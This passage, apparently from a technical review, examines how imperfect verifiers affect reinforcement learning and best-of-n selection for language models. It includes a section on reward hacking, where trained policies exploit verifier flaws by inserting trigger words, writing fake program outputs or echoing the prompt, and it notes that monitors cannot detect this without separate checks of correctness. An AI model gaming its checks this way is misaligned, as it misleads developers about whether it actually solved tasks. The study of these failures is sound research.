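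*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the minimum error in a normalized gradient estimate is inversely proportional to reward variance. The practical effect appears in an experiment in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), where removing the division step from the normalization improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when a preference-style reward model supplied noisy scores. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

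### Measuring useful spread

Low variance can still be a problem in GRPO. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of language models to judge whether science answers met a list of criteria. On a fixed test set, a classifier on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.864 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the two verdicts equal weight, compared with 0.835 for one on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. But the larger model's rewards were nearly constant within GRPO groups, while the smaller model's rewards varied more and trained a better policy. Xie and colleagues checked this variation on only eight groups per judge. Since GRPO rescales small differences, a likely explanation for the worse policy is that the larger model's remaining reward differences were only weakly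 related to answer quality.

Low variance can also come from the way a reward combines several criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows that averaging imperfectly correlated criteria reduces the variance. For example, the average of four uncorrelated criteria with equal variance has a quarter of the variance of each. GRPO cancels this reduction in scale by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the reduction matters mainly for methods that do not normalize.

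*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) ranks several programs per problem and reports Kendall's tau-b, partly in response to the argument about reward variance. This tests more of the order than picking the best program does. But tau-b ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a verifier that scores two answers 0.501 and 0.500 gets the same result as one that scores them 1 and 0.

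A reward's covariance with quality depends on both spacing and correctness. Within a problem, it equals the correlation between reward and quality times the standard deviation of each. GRPO divides by the reward's standard deviation, so in large groups the correlation is the main remaining difference between verifiers. For the problem with a 1% success rate, this correlation is 1 for the perfect verifier and about 0.2 for the lenient one.

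*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses covariance to predict the effect of changing a reward model without a training run. A developer samples about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy and scores them with both the current and the proposed reward model, using the same scaling as in training. For each prompt, the developer calculates the covariance between the change in reward and a trusted measure of quality, then averages the results across prompts. A positive average predicts that the new reward model will raise quality more than the old one. The forecast can fail once the policy has moved far from its starting point, so the developer repeats the measurement on new samples during training.

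## Random verifier errors in training and in selection

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, so that its TPR and FPR are the same for every problem and every wording of an answer. Few real verifiers behave this way, but researchers can easily simulate such errors by flipping some of a reliable checker's verdicts at random. Random errors can do much more damage in best-of-n than in training, because training averages over many answers while best-of-n depends on the verdicts for a single set of answers.

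### How much signal survives

Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the verifier returns 1 or 0, a correct answer's average reward is TPR and a wrong answer's is FPR. One formula covers both cases:

E[reward | c] = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·c = FPR + J·c.

If the policy solves the problem with probability p, the average reward in a large group is FPR + J·p. Subtracting this average leaves

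E[reward − group average | c] = J·(c − p).

The constant FPR cancels. A perfect verifier would leave c − p, so Youden's J is the share of the training signal that remains after the errors. If a fraction ε of verdicts is flipped at random, J is 1 − 2ε, so flipping 10% of verdicts leaves 80% of the signal and flipping 50% leaves none.

Accuracy on a fixed test set can rank verifiers differently than J (TPR − FPR) does. When 10% of answers are correct, a verifier that rejects every answer is 90% accurate, but its J is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. A verifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30% is only 71% accurate on the same answers, but its J is 0.5. The two measures give the same ranking when the test set has equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, because accuracy then equals (1 + J)/2.

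Verifiers with equal J can perform very differently in selection. The strict verifier from the earlier comparison (TPR 0.8, FPR 0) and the lenient one (TPR 1, FPR 0.2) both have a J of 0.8, so they produce the same expected update if training only subtracts the group average. But on the problem with a 10% success rate, best-of-16 was right about twice as often with the strict verifier.

### Why equal J can give unequal training speed

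GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which depends on the share of answers that the verifier accepts, a = FPR + J·p. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that the average advantage of correct answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by

J / √(a(1 − a)).

This formula holds for large groups. The table gives its value for three success rates.

| Policy's success rate | Perfect verifier | Strict | Lenient |
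|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.95 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.78 | 2.95 |

On hard problems, false acceptances add a lot of variance to rewards that would otherwise be mostly zero, and dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the signal. On easy problems, false rejections have the same effect. For a fixed J, a verifier that makes only false acceptances therefore slows training more than one that makes only false rejections when the success rate is below one half, and less when it is above one half.

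### Learning, stalling and reversing

Rad and colleagues used this advantage gap to predict the course of training. In their simplest model, each answer to a problem is either right or wrong, and the success rate p changes at the rate

dp/dt = η · J/√(a(1 − a)) · [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the gradient and the other from converting logits into probabilities. The sign depends only on J. If J is positive, the success rate climbs towards 100% on any problem that the policy sometimes solves. If J is zero, it has no tendency to move in either direction, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero.

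In this model, random errors with a positive J slow learning but do not change its final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 requires roughly twice as many training steps, but their equation gives that figure only for a success rate of 50%. If 25% of verdicts are flipped (J = 0.5), learning runs at about a third of its noise-free speed at a 10% success rate and about a ninth at 1%.

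The conclusion also depends on unlimited training without a drift penalty. Rad and colleagues found that with a penalty, the success rate settles between its starting value and 100%. A weaker signal makes it settle closer to the starting value, so random errors then lower the final success rate as well as delaying it.

They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using unit tests as the reference grader and randomly flipping some verdicts, each independently of the others. They trained with GRPO for 1,410 updates, using groups of eight and no drift penalty, with five runs per setting. The policy's initial success rate on validation problems was 12.8%. The table also shows how accurate each verifier would be if 12.8% of the answers it graded were correct.

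| TPR | FPR | J | Verifier's accuracy | Policy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 81% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 91% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 39% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 41% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The higher a verifier's J, the better the policy it trained. The verifier with 91% accuracy trained a worse policy than the one with 81%, because its accuracy came mainly from rejecting nearly every answer. The threshold was at a J of zero, as the theory predicts, with almost no change there and a collapse just below. The size of the collapse is surprising, though, because the equation predicts slower change at a J of −0.1 than at 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that longer, truncated answers may have lowered the effective J, because their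 training software gave truncated answers a reward of zero.

After two passes over the data, the policies still differed by several points, so the experiment does not show that noise leaves unchanged the performance that training eventually reaches. Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would do.

At a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues relate this to the last stage of training, when remaining errors shrink as 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer and as 1/t if it sometimes does. That would favour the verifier with only false acceptances, but they observed the opposite. The advantage gap explains the result better. At a 12.8% success rate and in large groups, the gap is 2.3 times as large with only false rejections as with only false acceptances. In groups of eight, the ratio is only about 1.25, because with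 false rejections 73% of the groups contain no accepted answer and provide no signal.

### Experiments in which training tolerated noise

Some policies learned well despite a lot of noise. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for every answer to some training questions. With 40% of questions affected, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, it failed to learn, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

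In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Each task has three unit tests, and an answer's reward was the share of tests it passed. Each time a task came up in training, the model wrote 16 answers, and the researchers reversed every test result for all 16 with a fixed probability.

The average validation score late in training was 89.0% without noise. It stayed within 1 point of that at flip rates up to 20% and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. That interval covers variation between training runs but not the choice of the 90 validation problems. The peak score was 8.3 points lower at 40% and 30.1 points lower at 50%. Even at 50%, the policy improved on its starting score, probably because the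 researchers never flipped a separate penalty for leaving out the code block.

Much of this tolerance comes from flipping whole groups. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so the policy takes a step backwards on that problem. With a 10% flip rate, it takes nine steps forward for each one back, and the average advantage is 0.8 times its noise-free value. Flipping each answer separately gives the same expected reward but scrambles the comparisons within the group. At a 10% flip rate, the peak score was 89.1% with whole-group flips and 86.4% with separate ones, compared with 90.0% without noise. The separate-flip result comes from only two runs, but one run with GLM4 9B, another language model, showed a similar difference. J therefore does not fully describe how errors affect training, even when the errors are unrelated to an answer's wording.

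Plesner and colleagues also varied FPR separately from FNR (the share of correct answers rejected). For each group, they randomly decided whether to turn passes into failures and, independently, whether to turn failures into passes. When both rates are 10%, 81% of groups keep their original rewards, 1% have them reversed, and the other 18% have the same reward for every answer in the group. When the rates differ, swapping them doesn't change the share of groups in each category, so the experiment can't show which kind of error is worse, as Plesner and colleagues acknowledge.

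Real checkers make correlated errors within a group. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 among eight answers to the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. But a checker that fails to parse the reference answer will usually reject every answer. That removes the signal for the problem without reversing it, so it should do less harm than flipping every verdict in the group.

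### Experiments in which noise did lasting harm

If random verifier errors only slow learning, more computation should make up for them. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tests this by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with random errors added to the verifier's judgments. Sampling more answers per problem gave sharply diminishing returns and didn't close the accuracy gap caused by the errors. This is evidence against treating extra computation as a substitute for a better verifier, but it doesn't quite test the theory's claim about where training ends up. The theory relies on more updates to offset a low J, whereas sampling more answers per problem makes each update less noisy and leaves fewer groups without any signal.

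False rejections reduced accuracy faster than false acceptances in these runs, but Rad and colleagues found the reverse. False rejections shrink the advantage gap more than false acceptances do when a policy solves more than half of its training problems. The two results are therefore compatible if the GSM8K policies solved most of their problems, since Rad and colleagues' policy solved far fewer than half.

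The training setup also affects how much noise reduces performance. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent flips lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a drift penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data but omitted GRPO's usual clipping. Restoring the clipping in a short test raised the result with noisy rewards by about 6 points.

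A developer who knows both error rates can correct for random errors by replacing each reward with (reward − FPR)/J. The average corrected reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the lenient verifier, an accepted answer still gets 1 and a rejected one gets −0.25. The correction also magnifies the noise when J is small. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed corrections based on separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections. These corrections improved training with both artificial and real verifier errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, developers have to apply such corrections after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel them.

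In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that corrections of this kind did not help in their experiments. They replaced reference answers in a maths training set with wrong answers produced by the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. When half were wrong, five modified training algorithms did no better overall than ordinary GRPO, including a correction from Cai and colleagues that was given the true error rates.

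Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict with results showing tolerance to noise to the type of noise. On a question with a wrong reference answer, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts wrong ones that match the reference, so J is negative for that question. These errors are systematic because they depend on the content of the answer. They push the policy in the same direction every time the question comes up, whereas fresh random flips partly cancel. The wrong reference answers were also mistakes that the policy already tended to make. Its average reward was 149% higher with entirely wrong reference answers than with correct ones.

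Zhu and Kang also found that some earlier evidence of tolerance came from contaminated data. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on entirely wrong reference answers performed within 5% of training on clean ones. Zhu and Kang checked the same data and excluded 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers, mostly because they were correct but written differently or missing from the answer key.

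Results near a J of zero are inconsistent too. When Zhu and Kang used random integers as reference answers, the checker must have rejected almost everything, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained policy. One possible cause is that normalization turns an occasional accidental match into a large update. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report that purely random rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards did not appear in Llama or OLMo models and mostly disappeared on a newer test. Researchers disagree about whether these gains came from clipping, from test problems in the model's original training data or from the strength of the model.

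### One noisy verifier in both uses

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used the same degraded verifiers for training and for selection. The policy was OLMo-2-0425-1B, a 1-billion-parameter base model prompted with three worked examples. The original verifier compared final answers on GSM8K, and Hou either flipped its verdicts at random or replaced it with one that checked only the answer's format.

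For selection, the untrained policy generated 32 answers to each of 512 questions. A random answer was right 20.9% of the time, and 77.2% of questions had at least one right answer. For training, GRPO made 80 updates, each using eight answers to each of 32 questions. Training with the exact checker raised accuracy on 1,319 test questions from 18.3% to 44.4%. The table shows how much of the exact checker's gain remained in selection and in training.

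| Verifier | Best-of-32 accuracy | Selection gain kept | Training gain kept (two seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 77.2% | 100% | 100% (one seed) |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% | 91%, 106% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% | 14% | 61%, 83% (different test) |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% | about 0% | not tested |
| Format check only | 21.3% | about 1% | 30%, 16% |

When 10% of the verifier's verdicts were flipped, training lost little or nothing, while selection lost 43% of its gain. Selection still gave higher accuracy. Best-of-32 with the noisy verifier was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% and 45.9% for single answers from the policies trained with it. However, the reranked policy had 32 attempts at each question, and the selection and training results come from different sets of questions.

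An equipment failure prevented the test-set evaluation at 30% flips, so Hou used 1,024 validation questions to compare the policies after 60 updates. The untrained policy scored 42.3%, much higher than on the test set, because it always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling. Training with the exact checker raised the score to 51.7%, and the two runs with 30% flips reached 48.1% and 50.1%. At this noise level, the flips noticeably lowered accuracy after training, but by much less than they lowered it in selection.

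Hou explains the difference by noting that training averages over the answers in a group, the 32 groups in an update and the 80 updates, so random errors partly cancel. Selection returns only one answer, so its errors can't cancel in this way. Hou also attributes the danger in selection to close competition among the top-scoring answers. For yes/no verdicts, low precision on hard problems is a more direct explanation. If 10% of verdicts are flipped and only 5% of answers are correct, about two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong.

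The other reason, according to Hou, is that GRPO's normalization exactly cancels the factor of 1 − 2ε. This conflicts with the advantage gap that Rad and colleagues derived, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the actual rewards, including the spread that the flips add, rather than that of the expected rewards. At a 20% success rate, 10% flips still reduce the advantage gap to about three-quarters of its noise-free value. The optimizer, Adam, can offset a uniform reduction in update size, but the gradients it uses for rescaling also include the noise. A simpler explanation for the small loss is that learning had begun to level off by 80 updates, at least on one seed, so somewhat slower progress made little difference.

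The experiment is also too small to rule out a moderate loss. A 20% loss would be 5.2 points of accuracy, but the two runs with 10% flips differed by 3.8 points, and there was only one run with the exact checker. Hou claims only that training was more robust than selection and does not claim that the percentages will hold elsewhere, because the policy was small, the questions were easy and the errors were artificial.

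The format check was nearly useless for selection because 94.2% of the untrained policy's answers had the right format. All the correct answers passed, but so did 93% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.07. Training then raised the share with the right format to 97%, where most groups of eight answers receive identical rewards. The check was about 24% accurate on the untrained policy's answers, while a verifier that rejected everything would have been about 82% accurate but provided no training signal.

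### Why best-of-32 fell short of the pooled precision

With 10% flips, selection did much worse than the precision formula seems to predict. A success rate of 20.9%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% give a precision of 70%, but best-of-32 reached only 53.1%. A shortage of samples can't explain the difference, since 32 answers almost always include at least one that the verifier accepts.

The formula overestimates the result because success rates vary between problems. Precision rises steeply at low success rates and then flattens. With 10% flips, precision rises from 0% to 50% as the success rate goes from 0% to 10%, but only to 69% when the success rate reaches 20%. Because the curve is concave, the average precision over a set of problems is lower than the precision at their average success rate.

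In Hou's sample, 22.8% of questions had no correct answer among the 32, so selection was certain to fail on them. The rest had an average success rate of 27%. If they were all equally hard, precision on them would be 77% and best-of-32 would be right on 59% of all questions. Differences in difficulty lower the figure further. If half of them had a success rate of 10% and half 44%, for example, the result would be 53%, almost exactly what Hou measured. The formula also overestimates the result at 30% flips, giving 38% where Hou measured 28.7%.

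## Systematic verifier errors that training amplifies

Random errors partly cancel during training because the policy can't predict them. A systematic error depends on a feature of the answer, such as a keyword, a format or a particular mistake, so the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. If the verifier accepts wrong answers that have the feature, training can make the feature more common, which raises the false positive rate above the one measured before training.

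The verifier with 99.9% accuracy in the earlier example had an error of this kind. If a policy learns to write only the misleading answers that this verifier accepts, the false positive rate rises from 0.2% to 100%, while accuracy on the old test set stays at 99.9%.

When a verifier systematically rejects correct answers that have a certain feature, training tends to reduce the error instead of amplifying it. Correct answers without the feature earn more reward, so the policy produces the feature less often.

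### Reward hacking as a feedback loop

In reward hacking, a policy gains reward from the verifier's errors without solving the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how this grows in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the policy's true success rate is p(1 − q), but the reward depends only on p. If p rises from 40% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 80%, the reward doubles but the success rate falls from 28% to 16%.

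For training with exact gradients, Moya and colleagues derived how fast the odds of an accepted answer being wrong change:

d/dt log(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The first term in the brackets is positive if an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. If the term is negative, it slows or reverses the growth of errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same. Errors that are already common therefore receive more reinforcement, which can make them even more common.

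In simulations with a simple policy, the change in correctness depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the researchers had taught the policy to use the hint before GRPO began, the experiment shows how far training can amplify an error but doesn't measure how often a policy will find one.

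The training record can't show whether the verifier accepted wrong answers, because the policy would have received the same rewards if every accepted answer had been correct. Moya and colleagues proved that no monitor can distinguish the two cases without separate information about correctness.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so the reference grader could score every answer during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four answers per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models started with a success rate of about 20% and reached about 90% when trained with an exact verifier.

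They then planted different errors in the exact verifier and sorted the results into four outcomes:

- **Ideal:** both error rates stay near zero and training proceeds as it would with the reference grader.
- **Delayed:** true reward lags behind but ends at a similar level.
- **Plateau:** true reward rises but levels off too low.
- **Collapse:** true reward eventually falls, usually to a very low level.

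The table shows the share of single answers that were correct on 500 new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects answers with a common equation marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
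| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delayed" is an optimistic description of some of these results. With half of the correct answers rejected at random, OLMo ended 13.5 points below its result with the exact verifier, and the experiment doesn't show that longer training would have closed the gap. There may also have been less learning than the plateaus suggest. Sampling from the untrained Qwen model at a lower temperature, which favours its most likely tokens, raised its success rate from 20.6% to 53.3%. Much of its improvement to between 64% and 69% could therefore come from less random sampling rather than better arithmetic.

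The main patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. All of these runs used the same kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers wrote the errors by hand.

### False rejections

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, even when one verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words, which kept the language detector from classifying its answers as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

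The policies could recover because they had another way to write a correct answer. If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, the policy has no alternative to switch to and learns nothing from those problems. A developer might also object to a policy that answers English questions in Chinese, although a grader that checks only the number would count this as full recovery.

### Answers close to the right one

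When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so the four answers to a problem usually scored the same and the policy had nothing to learn from the differences between them. True reward levelled off but did not collapse, probably because a policy has to do most of the calculation correctly to get close.

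Egashira and colleagues then cut the accepted range in half, keeping only the part above or only the part below the right answer. This verifier accepts fewer wrong answers, so its initial FPR is lower and its accuracy is higher. Yet the policies trained with it were worse than those trained with the symmetric range, especially for OLMo.

For example, suppose a policy's answers scatter by up to 5% on either side of a central value. If the verifier accepts anything within 10% of the right answer, a policy centered on the right answer always earns the reward. If the verifier accepts only answers from the right one to 10% above it, that policy loses the reward whenever its answer is too low. It would earn more reward if its answers were centered 5% too high.

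### Conditional advantage

The verifiers that accepted "Certainly" and "python" made the same kind of error but led to very different results. The policy trained with the first put "Certainly" at the start and then worked through the sum as usual, while the policy trained with the second wrote a short program followed by an invented output. In one example, it answered −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

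Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that show a feature:

C = (1/|S|) · Σ A*_i, summed over the answers in S,

where S is the set of answers with the feature and A*_i is the GRPO advantage that answer i would get from the reference grader. A developer can estimate it before training by sampling answers from the policy and grading them.

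For example, suppose a policy solves a problem 20% of the time. In a large group, the true rewards have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so a correct answer has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one −0.5. If answers with phrase A are right 30% of the time, their average advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.25. If answers with phrase B are right 15% of the time, their average advantage is 0.15 × 2 − 0.85 × 0.5 = −0.125.

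Suppose the verifier accepts any answer that contains the phrase, and the policy learns to include it every time but doesn't otherwise change. Learning then stops because every answer earns full reward. The success rate stays at 30% with phrase A, which is above the starting level, and at 15% with phrase B, which is below it.

The phrase's initial frequency affects whether it spreads. With four answers per problem, a phrase that appears in 12% of answers turns up in 40% of groups, while one that appears in 5% turns up in 19%. Meanwhile, the policy is getting better at arithmetic, and once most answers without the phrase are right, adding it gains little reward. A rare phrase may therefore never spread, particularly if correct answers seldom contain it.

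Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They give four examples.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

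Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. For instance, "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative advantage tended to disappear harmlessly. Phrases with a positive advantage usually led to a plateau, whether frequent or rare.

The four examples don't fit Gupta and Joshi's description of the loss as following conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. From the most negative product to the most positive, the final rewards are 0.02, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.68. Gupta and Joshi also tested only phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of answers, so the results provide little evidence about a feature found in one answer in a thousand.

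The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" made the verifier accept a wrong answer only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the error and learned almost as well as with the exact verifier. This makes sense because a policy that is right more than half the time would lose reward by switching to a trigger that works half the time.

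The same error can affect different policies differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so that trigger had no effect on it. But when the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, this policy collapsed unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%, while the other two only plateaued. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the policy could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not push it to improve.

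### Occasional use of the reference grader

A developer who can't run the reference grader at every training step might run it at some of them. In the settings that had plateaued, Egashira and colleagues found that using it once every 10 steps mostly delayed improvement instead of stopping it. With "python", training still collapsed, only slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required using the reference grader every second step.

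This usually didn't remove the error. The policy kept writing the trigger but combined it with correct arithmetic, and the false positive rate still rose to nearly 100%. The imperfect verifier then gave every answer the same reward, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the reference grader. The verifier would also have been useless for reranking that policy's answers.

Moya and colleagues checked accepted answers for correctness and adjusted each update to make the wrong ones less likely, without slowing the rise in acceptance. On the digit task, this raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they checked a quarter. The task had a single planted shortcut, which a small sample can expose. A verifier with many unrelated errors would probably require checking more answers.

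### Code tests with natural errors

Experiments with planted errors don't show what happens with the errors that verifiers already have. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with the programming tasks in MBPP, whose original unit tests accept some wrong programs. These errors are systematic because the same wrong program passes every time. Zhang preregistered the study, including the main comparison and its margin.

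Zhang trained the policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 tasks for 400 steps of GRPO without a drift penalty. In five runs, a program earned the reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In five others, it had to pass the extra MBPP+ tests instead, about 105 per task. Zhang then used extra tests to score all the policies on 292 other tasks.

The policies trained with the extra tests were ahead by only 0.20 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74), well within the preregistered margin of 1.5 points. The original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but caused almost no measurable loss in true performance.

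The plateaus and collapses from the planted-error experiments did not recur. False acceptances made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share didn't grow in two other small models either, even in new runs of 800 steps, although the test on one of those models could have missed a moderate rise.

The study is weaker evidence that the harm is small, because training raised accuracy on the held-out tasks by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, which left little improvement for a bad verifier to prevent. The interval's upper end, 0.74 points, is between a quarter and a half of that improvement. The study also tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on short programs.

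Because the errors didn't grow, a measurement made before training stayed useful. Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained policy and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances during training. In a later check, only about half of the false acceptances were wrong programs. Many of the others failed because the extra tests, which served as the reference grader, were faulty.

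Zhang argues that training mostly rewarded mistakes the policy already made rather than teaching it new ones. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. The wrong programs also had no obvious common feature for the policy to learn. In the largest recurring group of errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

### Errors shared across problems

Part of the disagreement may come from how many problems the same error works on. The word "python" earned the reward on every sum, while a wrong program passes the tests for one task. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this difference with 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a language model of about 100,000 parameters. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the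 verifier's FPR.

Before training, the wrong answer that the verifier accepted made up about 13% of the probability that the policy gave to accepted answers. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer. When all the problems shared the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. The difference was much larger with ordinary GRPO, where the share fell by 10 percentage points with different wrong answers and rose by 66 with a shared one.

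This happens because all the problems use the same model parameters. An update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one problem also tends to make it more likely on others. Training on problems where the verifier accepts that answer raises its probability, and training on problems where the verifier rejects it lowers the probability. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

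They also compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a verifier, and so improved its static accuracy equally. Removing the wrong answer shared by all problems led to a true accuracy of 98.7% after training, compared with 90.9% for removing wrong answers specific to single problems. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 to 38 percentage points.

Li and colleagues suggest this could explain why some studies find amplification and others don't, but they haven't tested the idea on a full-sized language model. A few cases with less artificial verifiers fit the idea. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted stock openings to an argument, whatever the question. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another yes/no judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into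 empty answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a verifier that accepted too much lost true reward in every replication run.

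## Answer checkers that scored higher and trained no better

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested the same maths answer checkers on labelled answers and in reinforcement learning. The checker that scored best on the labelled answers trained a policy no better than a much lower-scoring checker did. When the researchers fine-tuned the weaker checker to raise its scores, reinforcement learning with it collapsed.

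### The labelled answers

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets used for reinforcement learning: MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. Four language models supplied 8,000 answers, 2,000 per dataset. GPT-4o was the reference grader and compared each final result with the reference answer, ignoring the reasoning.

Two people following the same instructions labelled 1,000 answers, including 200 from a science dataset. Their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.93. This shows that GPT-4o compared answers reliably, but it doesn't test whether the reference answers were right.

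The researchers tested three rule-based checkers. The one from Verl, a training library, mostly compares strings, while those from Qwen-Math and Hugging Face also parse mathematical notation. On answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the four models, precision was about 99% or higher on every maths dataset. The table shows the TPR, which the researchers call recall.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
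|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
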